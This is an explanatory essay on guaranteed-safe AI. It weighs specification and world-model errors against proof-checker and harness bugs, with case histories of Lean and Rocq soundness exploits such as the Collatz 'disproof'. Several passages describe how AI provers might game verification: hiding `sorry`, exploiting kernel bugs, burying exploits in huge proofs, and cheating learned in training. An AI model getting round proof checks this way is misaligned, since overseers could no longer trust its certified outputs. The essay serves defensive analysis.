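# Specification errors and proof-checker errors: which limits guaranteed-safe AI?

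## What does a safety proof for an AI system claim, and where can it be wrong?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which people would use an AI system only if it came with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal safety specification. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove, rather than test, that a program or chip does what its specification requires. A 2024 position paper set out the framework, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of its co-authors, explains the motive. Developers now judge an AI system's safety mainly by testing it for unsafe behaviour, often with help from outsiders who try to provoke it, and they patch what they find. Nobody can test every input in every place where a system might run, so this approach cannot put a firm limit on the risk. A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases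 at once, as a proof in geometry covers every triangle.

The proposals keep an AI system behind a barrier and release only outputs that pass the check. This is narrower than the name suggests, because they do not aim to give the system good goals. The co-author recommends the method for problems such as running an electrical grid or a supply chain, where the science is solid, and advises against it for chatbots, because formal safety rules for open-ended conversation seem infeasible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has paid for research of this kind since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's programme director, Nora Ammann, lists cryptographic software, processors, medical devices and water systems among the things that might one day come with such proofs.

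### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, detailed enough to predict the effects of a given output from the AI system. The safety specification is a property the system must have, stated in terms of that model. The verifier checks that the system has this property relative to the world model and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

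Suppose that a company wants to certify a warehouse robot never to touch a person at more than 0.5 metres per second. (The example and its figures are hypothetical.) The world model describes the floor, the robot's brakes and sensors, and the ways in which people may stand or walk. The specification is a single line about contact and speed. Put together, they give the theorem that the verifier has to check:

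*For every motion that the world model allows when the robot runs this control program, and for every time t, if the robot is in contact with a person at t, then its speed at t is at most 0.5 m/s.*

The simplest case shows what a proof of this looks like. A person stands still at distance d, the robot approaches at speed v, and full braking slows it at the rate μg, where μ is the friction between wheels and floor and g is the acceleration of gravity. Define

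B = v² − 0.25 − 2μgd.

While the robot brakes, v² falls at the rate 2μgv. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, so the term 2μgd also falls at the rate 2μgv, and B stays constant. If the control program always starts to brake before B rises above zero, then B is at most zero at the moment of contact, when d = 0. Therefore v² ≤ 0.25, and the speed is at most 0.5 m/s. Engineers call a function like B a barrier certificate. Finding one for a real machine may take a long search, but checking it takes comparatively little work.

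Such proofs already exist for real control algorithms. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) presents machine-checked proofs that cover a robot controller's discrete choices together with the robot's continuous motion, and that hold despite uncertain sensors and imperfect actuators. It defines "safe" in four ways. Static safety concerns only stationary obstacles. Passive safety allows a collision with a moving obstacle if the robot is standing still at the time. Passive friendly safety adds that the robot must leave others enough room to stop, and passive orientation safety accounts for the robot's limited field of view. The paper also proves liveness, meaning that the robot can still reach its goal, because a robot that never moved could also count as safe.

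The 2024 position paper grades each part of the framework by rigour. World models range from no explicit model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect and models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. Specifications range from none to a complete formal account of what people want. Most practical proposals fall well short of a complete account. The co-author's defence, for example, describes specifying which states of a particular system are acceptable.

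The upper levels of the scale for verifiers are distinguished by the type of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens, while a sound bound establishes that its probability is no greater than a stated figure, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* places sound bounds at levels 8 and 9. At levels 6 and 7 it places proofs that an estimate would converge on a correct bound given enough computation, which are weaker because the current estimate may still be wrong. A high grade on one scale does not make up for a low grade on another, so even a flawless proof about a learned simulator establishes something only about the simulator.

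### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software in which people or programs write statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a machine to check. The user writes a statement and a proof meant to derive it, by rules of inference, from axioms that the system accepts without proof. A small component called the kernel checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

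Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, demonstrate the mechanism in a small logic. For every formula A there is a type, pf(A), whose members are the proofs of A. A rule of inference is a primitive way of making these proofs. One rule takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, and returns a proof of B. Another takes a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and returns a proof of "A implies B".

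With these two rules, a user can prove that implication is transitive. The user starts with a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of "B implies C". Given any proof of A, applying the first implication gives a proof of B, and applying the second then gives a proof of C. This procedure turns any proof of A into a proof of C, so the other rule makes it a proof of "A implies C". The checker confirms that each piece has the type its place requires, which takes no mathematical insight, much as a compiler stops a programmer from adding a number to a date. Lean and Rocq use the same principle with richer logics.

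Programs that search for proofs tend to be large and hard to trust, and an AI prover is larger and more opaque than anything Appel and colleagues had in mind. The remedy is to trust only the checker, or kernel. Even if the prover is buggy or hostile, its output doesn't count as a proof until the kernel accepts it. Logicians call this the De Bruijn criterion. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page, demonstrates it with a toy proof assistant. Even when a session shows no goals left to prove, the final step fails if the finished certificate contains a hole or proves an easier formula instead.

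This works only if the prover supplies nothing but the proof. A prover who could also add axioms could add one that proves any formula, including "false", in one line, and one who could choose the statement could pick one that doesn't establish safety. The definitions that the statement uses must be protected too, because they determine what it means. Appel and colleagues therefore count every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly, as part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean.

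They also measured the size of that base. Their application was proof-carrying code, an early relative of guaranteed-safe AI. In proof-carrying code, a stranger sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run. Here "safe" meant only that the program, running on a Sparc processor, never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes outside a given range of memory. To express this, they described the processor as a relation between one machine state and the next, and left forbidden steps out of the relation. A state is then safe if every state reachable from it has a successor.

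The whole trusted base was fewer than 2,700 lines of code, with 1,865 for the specification and roughly 800 for the program that checked and loaded the proofs. Within the specification, the definition of safety took 105 lines and the description of the processor took 1,465. The processor description was therefore most of what a reader had to take on trust, even though the designers had tried to make the trusted part as small as they could. These counts measure how much a careful person would have to read, not how often the lines are wrong. A theorem about memory access is also much simpler than one about people walking around a warehouse.

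### Four ways for an accepted proof to mislead

A **checker error** is a fault in the kernel, or in the compiler, runtime or hardware under it, that can lead the kernel to accept something that does not follow from the axioms. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets a prover "prove" a false statement. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so one such proof makes every other statement provable. Even if the robot's control program drove at 3 m/s and never braked, a prover that knew of the bug could submit a proof of the 0.5 m/s theorem, and the kernel would accept it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) each record the repair of a soundness bug in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

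The scripts around every kernel compile the files, call the kernel, read its answer and report a pass or a fail. A **harness error** occurs when they report a pass even though the kernel never accepted a complete proof of the intended statement. In Lean, for example, a user can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which Lean turns into an extra axiom that asserts whatever was missing. The robot's prover might derive the safety theorem from a lemma that the brakes always act in time, store the lemma in a separate file, and leave its proof as `sorry`.

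According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor still shows double check marks beside the main theorem when an imported result depends on `sorryAx`, because the marks cover only the step from the imported results to that theorem. A script that relies on the same information also reports a pass. The kernel correctly accepts the theorem given this extra axiom, which anyone can find by asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms.

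Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommend checking them with a tool named comparator. The customer writes a challenge file that contains the statement, and the prover returns a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the proof, and then checks that the statement and all its definitions match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. At the strictest setting, several independently written kernels must accept the proof.

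That closes the gap with `sorry`, but it adds more software that must be trusted. Reservoir, the package index for Lean, lists some of the conditions for trusting it: the sandbox must have no hole that the solution can exploit, and nobody may run the tool from a privileged account. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Jason Rute (2025) wanted such a tool to avoid even Lean's own command for listing axioms, because that command is user-interface code and may have bugs.

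**Specification error.** Suppose the kernel and the scripts both work and the theorem is true. The robot is carrying a 20-kilogram crate on its flat top when a person steps out. It brakes hard to get below the limit, and the crate slides off the front onto the person's foot. The robot itself has touched nobody, and the specification covers contact with the robot's body but not with its load. This specification is weak, meaning that it demands less than people intended, so unsafe behaviour satisfies it. It even encourages the hard braking that made the crate slide off.

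A specification can also be weak because of a definition it relies on. If "contact" were formally defined as the centre of the robot coinciding with the centre of the person, contact would never occur in the model, and the theorem would hold for any control program. A manager who read only the one-line specification would not notice the problem. Appel and colleagues wrote in 2003 that "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." The Lean Language Reference likewise says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended.

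A **world-model error** occurs when the environment differs from its description. If the world model gives the floor a friction value of 0.6, the barrier certificate requires a robot moving at 2 m/s to start braking at least 0.32 metres from a person. But the real floor is damp, with a friction value of 0.3. The robot starts to brake at 0.32 metres, slows half as sharply as the model predicts, and hits the person at almost 1.5 m/s. This happens even though the specification is right and every line of the proof follows from the axioms.

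The framework includes two ways to deal with this. First, a world model can be inexact as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for whatever the real environment does. The company could replace "friction is 0.6" with "friction is at least 0.3", and the robot would then have to brake from 0.64 metres. The robot would be slower, but the guarantee would hold on the damp floor, though not on a patch of oil. Second, a monitor can check measurements against the model while the robot is in use and hand control to a more cautious backup when they differ. It might detect the damp floor the first time the robot brakes. It would miss the crate if the crate moved as the model predicted, because the measurements would match the model. Whether these methods are good enough outside software is disputed, and critics including Andrew Dickson think they are not.

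Errors in the harness and the world model fit poorly into the usual division between checker errors, where the machine accepts a bad proof, and specification errors, where it accepts a good proof of the wrong thing. A harness error looks like a checker error from outside, since a submission passes that should have failed, but a perfect kernel would not have helped the company whose script overlooked `sorry`. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that the pass rates developers report for AI provers involve a related confusion, because they combine whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the statement is empty. The harness can deal with a fake proof, but a mismatched or empty statement is a specification error, which rerunning the kernel will not reveal.

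World-model error is often counted as specification error. Appel and colleagues, for example, included the description of the processor in their specification, and by that count "the specification" is mostly world model. Guaranteed-safe AI separates the two, which is useful because they call for different work. Measurement can correct the world model's value for the friction of a floor, but it can't show that the company forgot to require that crates not fall. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because nobody can write a clause about loads until the world model includes them.

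### Binding risk

The binding risk is the source of error that sets the overall chance of harm, so that reducing the others changes little. Write c, h, s and w for the chances that an accepted proof misleads through the checker, the harness, the specification and the world model. If the four are small and independent, the chance that at least one of them misleads is close to

c + h + s + w.

If s were a hundred times as large as each of the others, a perfect kernel would lower the total by about 1%. If c were the large one, the same would be true of a perfect specification. (A misleading proof is not yet an injury, of course. A robot with a worthless certificate may happen to brake well.)

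The sum treats the four chances as fixed, which is reasonable for a human author who makes honest mistakes but less so for an AI system under strong pressure to get its proofs accepted. The system may look for the fault that is easiest to exploit, and if people repair that fault, it may turn to another. Which risk limits safety the most can therefore depend on who or what writes the proofs and which faults people have already fixed.

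The distinction matters because different errors require different expertise. Logicians can verify a kernel but have no special knowledge of warehouse floors, while a safety officer who knows about falling crates may never have read a formal definition. Ammann expects the second kind of expertise to matter more as AI systems take over the search for proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA moved £18 million that it had set aside for fine-tuning AI models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described expanding that work from controlling physical systems to mathematical assurance more generally, including verifying software and hardware.

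The planned tooling budget covers both specifications and proof checking. It includes software that helps people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It also includes a new proof store that runs many checks in parallel, close to the AI models that generate the proofs, so that no single kernel holds up the work. Everyone would have to trust the new code in a checker built for that speed, unless a small kernel rechecked its results.

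## How often have proof checkers accepted false theorems?

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle whether any other system gave stronger guarantees of soundness, and whether anyone had evidence that the difference mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but that unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties had spoilt many. These are mostly world-model errors and specification errors, in the terms used above.

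Mark Adams, who wrote a small prover called HOL Zero, agreed that users had more important worries but still wanted developers to deal with soundness bugs. At the time, formal proof was largely confined to universities and a handful of specialist companies. If it became a big business, Adams expected clients to outsource proofs to contractors, and he thought commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit the bugs. He was already paying $100 to anyone who found a new soundness bug in HOL Zero.

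Paulson was describing people who want to know whether a theorem is true, while Adams had in mind people who want to get it accepted. An AI system trained to pass the check is more like the second group. Testing the two claims requires counting both the soundness bugs that a determined searcher can find and the false results that anyone has believed because of such a bug.

### The record before 2026

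Rocq, formerly called Coq, has the most detailed public record. Its developers list critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0 (2004) in a file called *critical-bugs.md*. As of version 8.20 (2024), the file has 49 entries for fixed bugs and 6 for open ones, or between two and three a year. Not every entry means that someone could prove a false statement. For some bugs nobody has worked out an exploit, and a few affect only the commands that report what a proof assumes. But even if half of the entries were harmless, the rate would still be more than one a year.

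The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, was in what the developers call conversion machines. To check a proof, a kernel must often decide whether two expressions count as the same because they compute to the same value, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. Rocq can run such computations on a fast virtual machine or compile them to native code, and both methods involve a lot of code that has little to do with logic. In one bug, the virtual machine mixed up a type's basic building blocks if there were more than 256 of them. In another, the native compiler translated two different names, `α` and `__U03b1_`, into the same name, which was enough to identify True with False. Sixteen of the 19 bugs did not affect coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, mostly because it omits the virtual machine and the native compiler.

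Seven more bugs concerned universes, the levels Rocq sorts types into to prevent paradoxes like the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Others were in the module system or the rules for recursive definitions. Six were conflicts involving library axioms. One of those axioms misdescribed the built-in "less than or equal" test for floating-point numbers, so anyone who used the axiom could prove False. This was a specification error, although it was in the proof assistant's own library.

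The developers also rate how likely an honest user is to run into each bug. Many ratings are similar to "unlikely to be activated by chance", and several bugs need a specially written plugin or a hand-made file. But in versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, a faulty multiplication routine made every computation with one library for large numbers wrong on 32-bit machines. Another bug, which the developers thought someone could exploit by mistake, was found when a developer ran coqchk on a large library of formalized mathematics.

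Some known bugs stay open for years. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes one of the six that was still present in Rocq 9.2.0. A user can switch off universe checking, prove False, and pass on the result in a way that makes the command for listing assumptions report none. Rocq's developers rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk, which rejects the file.

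There is no comparable count for Isabelle and HOL Light, only testimony. In 2012, Adams recalled that most, perhaps all, HOL-family provers had at some point mishandled delicate operations such as substitution, in which the kernel replaces a variable with an expression. People had found unsoundness in the 1990s. He thought the remaining risk in the kernels' logic was small because the kernels had been used so much, but he wished developers would publish every soundness problem they discovered.

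A proof checker with a small kernel can still accept a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines, and its author, John Harrison, had proved it consistent. Adams could nevertheless prove False in about five lines of code without leaving a trace. Harrison's proof covered the rules of inference but not the surrounding programming language, in which users write their proofs. That language has features that let a program change values it should not be able to.

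A short list of known bugs can also mean that few people have looked for them. Years of honest use had not exposed the Lean bug behind the false "disproof" described below, even though, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, the bug was present in every version before 4.32.2.

### Searches in the first half of 2026 and in Rocq

On 4 January 2026, Hanson (2026) posted a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to the Lean community's chat server, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. The proof passed SafeVerify, a tool that screens Lean proofs for cheating. It gave the kernel a negative number in place of a natural number, which can't be negative. The kernel then computed that this number was neither at most a certain value nor greater than it, and the proof derived the theorem from that contradiction.

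Tristan Stérin used agents running on Anthropic's Claude to look for bugs of this kind in Rocq and Lean, and they found seven. Public vulnerability database entries from later that year describe several ways to prove False in Rocq. Some of these may be among Stérin's seven, so adding the two sets could count the same bug twice.

Two of the database entries concern the guard checker, the part of Rocq's kernel that checks that recursive definitions terminate. It accepts a definition only if every recursive call works on a smaller piece of the original argument. Without this rule, a definition that never terminates can yield a number equal to its own successor, which is enough to derive False. Red Hat (2026) recorded both bugs. In one, the guard checker examined a function's calls to itself but missed calls between functions defined together. In the other, the checker missed a function that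 passed itself as an argument to a second recursive function.

A third entry, OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, describes a bug in how Rocq tracked whether universe checking was on. A user may switch off universe checking for a single module. When the module closed, Rocq restored the main setting but not a second copy, which the kernel used. If the user then checked the setting, Rocq reported that checking was on, even though the kernel still accepted paradoxical types.

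Patrick Hulin found the next Lean bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The bug concerned free variables, which have meaning only inside the passage that introduces them. The kernel rejected any definition or theorem containing a stray free variable, but accepted "opaque" declarations (ones whose contents Lean hides from later proofs) with the same defect.

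Exploiting Hulin's bug requires a metaprogram, which is a program in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file. People write metaprograms to automate proofs, but a metaprogram can also pass a declaration directly to the kernel, skipping the checks that Lean makes on ordinary source text. The Lean Language Reference plays down the bug because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, which exports a proof and rechecks it separately, was not affected. The next bug was more serious because it also got through comparator.

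### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that anyone can carry out on paper. Start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. No one has proved it in nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, a second Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported the bug, which became issue 14576.

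De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to nested inductive types. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops it.) An inductive type is one that a user defines by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its own definition uses it inside another type, such as a list. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person's name together with a list of smaller family trees.

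The kernel has no direct rules for such a definition, so it first rewrites the definition into a simpler one and then checks the result. To do this, it generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of "list" that can hold only trees. This method works as long as everything in the original definition appears in the rewritten version.

Some types, however, have a phantom parameter, which appears in the type's name but not in its contents. Suppose a library defines "list with a label", where the label is part of the type but no list stores it. When the kernel makes its private copy for trees, it drops the label because the copy doesn't use it. The kernel checked only this copy, so a prover could put a meaningless expression in the label.

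*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes the expression that exposed the flaw. It was a projection, an instruction to read a particular field of a record, and it named one kind of record but was applied to another. Because of the missing check, the kernel accepted the projection and could then treat a value as having the wrong type, which led to a proof of False. The published file also made two expressions collide in the kernel's cache, but Lutra Security notes that this was only a technique for reaching the flaw.

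Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated bug and passed the file because it did not verify which kind of record a projection named. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's fix came a week before the report of the Lean bug, but the Collatz file passed a week-old version without the fix. Whoever or whatever built the proof had filled the one place that Lean's kernel never inspected with an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation to de Moura, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

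The Lean team proposed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference dates the patched version, 4.32.2, to the same day. Brossard wrongly wrote in a security advisory of 2 August that no stable release had the fix yet. Brossard also built a demonstration for version 4.31.0 in which Lean, at its strictest checking setting, accepted a proof that 0 = 1 and reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

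In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. His own system, Isabelle, follows an older plan by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which theorems belong to a protected type and only the functions that implement the rules of inference can create them. Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can recheck, and Paulson thinks systems built this way are the ones that end up with everything in the kernel. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows a "new and monstrous" one will turn up tomorrow.

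De Moura sees the stored proof as an advantage because a kernel can check it in a separate process that the prover's code can't interfere with. He rejected a suggestion to restrict metaprograms so that nobody could express the Collatz attack, because an attacker can also write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations without relying on any earlier safeguard. Against a hostile prover this seems the stronger point, and Adams's five-line attack on HOL Light supports it, since a small kernel offers little protection if the prover's program can bypass it. Paulson's point concerns how many bugs a kernel is likely to have, and the Collatz bug was in the kind of elaborate feature he was complaining about.

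### What OpenAI's models found next

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had led to six further fixes. According to the release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), three fixed soundness bugs, one a possible soundness bug, and two mistakes with no known effect on soundness. Nanoda caught all of them.

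Only one of the three soundness bugs could be exploited in an exported proof and so mislead people who used comparator without a second kernel. It involved the distinction between propositions and data. Lean lets a user describe the level of a type by an expression, and the kernel failed to recognise that some expressions might simplify to the level of propositions. The other two bugs needed a malicious metaprogram inside Lean's own process, as Hulin's did.

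Lean version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed three more ways to prove False (Lean 2026). Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models. They were very different from one another.

The first flaw was in a shortcut for testing whether two expressions are equal. The kernel's test sometimes fails to confirm a true equality. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel put expressions it had found equal into one group, then treated everything in that group as equal. Its result for a and c therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a rule for recursion whose type didn't match the way the rule computed. An OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from this flaw.

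The second involved proof irrelevance. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must never let anyone extract data from a proof, because two equal proofs could then yield different data. Before it reads a field, the kernel checks whether the value is a proof. When the kernel could not simplify the value's type enough to tell, it treated the value as not being a proof, when it should have rejected the expression. Nanoda had the same fault and accepted the false proof.

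The third was in the runtime, the software on which Lean's kernel runs. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion references it wrapped round to zero, and the runtime could free an object that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of False. Reading the kernel's logical rules would not have revealed the error, which did not affect kernels that don't use Lean's runtime.

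In the notes for version 4.34.0, Lean (2026) stresses that all three bugs needed deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, but not to someone who only compiles their own work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) refers to a postmortem of 24 August on this "bug hunt" and announces new kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency.

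A last case looks like a kernel bug but came from trusting compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents another very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For an enormous starting position, Lean's logical definition of one text-slicing function returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string was not empty. The proof relied on an option that tells Lean to trust compiled code, and Lean lists that trust as an extra axiom, which anyone who checked the proof's axioms would have seen.

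### How rare are false theorems?

Lean fixed eight soundness bugs and one possible soundness bug between 22 July and 21 August 2026, according to the labels in its release notes. Selsam's work with OpenAI's models accounted for six of the eight. Rocq's list took about twenty years to reach 55 entries. The systems differ and the lists use different standards for inclusion, so the ratio between the rates means little. Still, the numbers very likely reflect people and their models searching harder. The code had not suddenly become worse, and the Collatz bug, at least, had been in Lean as long as the feature itself.

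The July search also missed some bugs. By 10 August the team had added extra checks to the kernel, and by 21 August it was repairing three more soundness bugs. De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard).

The eight faults would not have been equally useful to a cheating prover. A customer who exported every proof and rechecked it with both Lean's kernel and an up-to-date nanoda would have been exposed to only one, a fault in how both kernels handled proof irrelevance. The next section discusses how far this protection can be trusted as the searchers improve.

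No one relied on the false results in any of the cases above. Hanson and Trail of Bits announced their absurd theorems as exploits. The Collatz file was public for three days before Gopinathan identified the bug, but it doesn't seem to have deceived the people who read it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post by two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, describes the file as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, whose product uses a verified proof checker. They say that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find out that it was a cheat.

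Proof checkers probably accept few false theorems by accident, because a soundness bug misleads an honest mathematician only if they try to prove something false, happen to use an obscure combination of features that the kernel mishandles, and notice nothing odd about the argument. Exploits like the one for Collatz also need a metaprogram that no ordinary proof would contain. According to de Moura, the new kernel with a consistency proof has now checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. If that kernel was compiled correctly, nothing in Mathlib depended on the bugs in the old one.

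So Paulson's 2012 observation has held up for the people he was describing. It is weaker evidence about proofs that nobody reads, which are becoming common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 (roughly 325) came with some Lean code. Three of the papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is mildly encouraging for Lean, but nobody had yet systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-generated proofs. Any false theorem that Lean accepted would also be missing from the count until someone noticed it.

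For honest authors, the chance that a checker bug makes an accepted proof misleading has been very small. For a prover that searches for bugs to exploit, the chance depends on whether a usable bug exists at the time and whether the prover is capable enough to find it. Issue 14576 was repaired one hour after Gopinathan reported it, but that is little evidence about that chance, because a prover that had found the bug a year earlier and not reported it could have used it for that whole year.

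It isn't even certain that every bug on the list came from someone looking for bugs. Max and Thomas point out that some of those OpenAI reported may have surfaced when a model cheated during training, a possibility that a later section takes up. They have bet $256 on what happens next. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it in public discussion, and it still takes 48 hours or more for anyone to discover that it is flawed. (A subtly wrong statement would count as well as a bug in Lean.)

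Max expects this because training rewards models for getting past the check, and such training has regularly produced models that cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he expects reviewers to catch them. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and look wrong once someone checks them in a second way. For example, if a reader writes out the malformed type from the Collatz file as ordinary source text, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He worries more about a small exploit buried in a very large proof, because a language model can easily produce 100 million lines of code.

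## Can proof checkers be made reliable faster than AI finds their bugs?

Nobody will read a proof of 100 million lines, so if a prover hides an exploit in one, another program has to catch it. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), the logician Mario Carneiro considers testing a weak defence. Tests are good at exposing frequent faults, but soundness bugs are rare and usually occur in cases the developer never thought of. Since the summer of 2026, Lean's developers have worked on other defences: simpler kernels, rechecking in isolation, several independent checkers, and checkers that are themselves proved correct.

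### Smaller kernels

Paulson would rather derive a feature from a few axioms than build it into the kernel. For example, instead of adding a rule that the natural numbers exist, a user can define an operation that turns any set X into the set containing zero and the successor of everything in X. The smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged is {0, 1, 2, …}. A mistake in such a construction may make it fail, but it can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step against the original axioms. Paulson compares deriving recursive functions this way to breaking rocks, since it takes much more work than building them in.

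Lean's history gives him some support. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel, largely for speed, with fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections. Soundness bugs followed, and the Collatz "disproof" used two of these features.

Developers may be able to simplify Lean's proof checkers somewhat. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) describes a tool he announced in August 2026 that constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones. It also produces ordinary Lean proofs of the rules for computing with the new type. A checker that used the tool would need built-in rules for only those five types. Other developers are simplifying the official kernel's rules and writing smaller kernels.

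Making the kernel smaller doesn't protect against flaws in the software around it. Adams's attack on HOL Light exploited the programming language, so having a kernel of only 500 lines did not prevent it. A kernel without fast arithmetic would also be slow to check proofs that depend on long calculations.

### Rechecking in isolation

Lean 4.35.0 added the command `lake check`, which exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, using the official kernel without the rest of Lean. The export contains declarations and proofs but no running code, so a metaprogram in the original files can't interfere with the kernel's memory. Judging by the labels in Lean's release notes, this stops three of the five soundness bugs that the developers had fixed by 10 August.

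Rechecking an exported proof with the same kernel in a cleaner environment doesn't stop two of the bugs, including the Collatz bug. In that case, the kernel failed to check part of a declaration. The malformed part survives the export intact, so the same kernel wrongly accepts the proof again.

### Does a second checker help?

Lean stores its proofs, so an independent kernel can recheck them. In July 2026 Paulson objected that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and said the Collatz file was like finding that the spare doesn't start either.

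Two days later, de Moura published contrary evidence. Nanoda had caught every mistake Selsam had just found in the official kernel, and an up-to-date copy of Nanoda would have caught the Collatz file too.

Paulson and de Moura can both be right. Paulson was asking whether a second checker had ever caught an error, and in Selsam's cases it hadn't, because Selsam was searching the kernel directly. De Moura's evidence concerns whether nanoda would have caught the error if a prover had used those bugs. That seems the more useful test of a defence against future provers, since hardly anyone had tried to get false proofs accepted before 2026. Rocq's bug list also contains something close to the case Paulson had not seen, the bug that was discovered when a developer ran coqchk on a large library.

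A second checker adds more protection if its bugs are independent of the first one's. Suppose each of two checkers has a 5% chance of containing a bug that a given prover can exploit. If those chances are independent, the chance that both checkers are vulnerable is 0.25%. But if there is a 1% chance that they share an exploitable bug, the joint risk is at least 1%, or four times as high.

The most obvious way for checkers to share a bug is through copied code. Lean4lean, an external checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, also had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official kernel. It also uses the official kernel's data structure for expressions, so a fault in that structure affects both programs. Writing new code in another language avoids these problems, but the checkers can still share flawed ideas. Nanoda was written independently in Rust and had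 the same flaw in its handling of proof irrelevance as the official kernel.

A single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers. According to the Lean Language Reference, the Collatz bug let a prover do this because the part that Lean's kernel skipped could hold any expression, including one that triggered the other checker's bug. A bug that required one particular expression there would have been much less useful against two kernels.

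Running more checkers still makes cheating harder, because one file has to get past all of them. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them. The protection depends on people running current versions, and after the Collatz episode the Lean team began tracking nanoda daily on its public checking site.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

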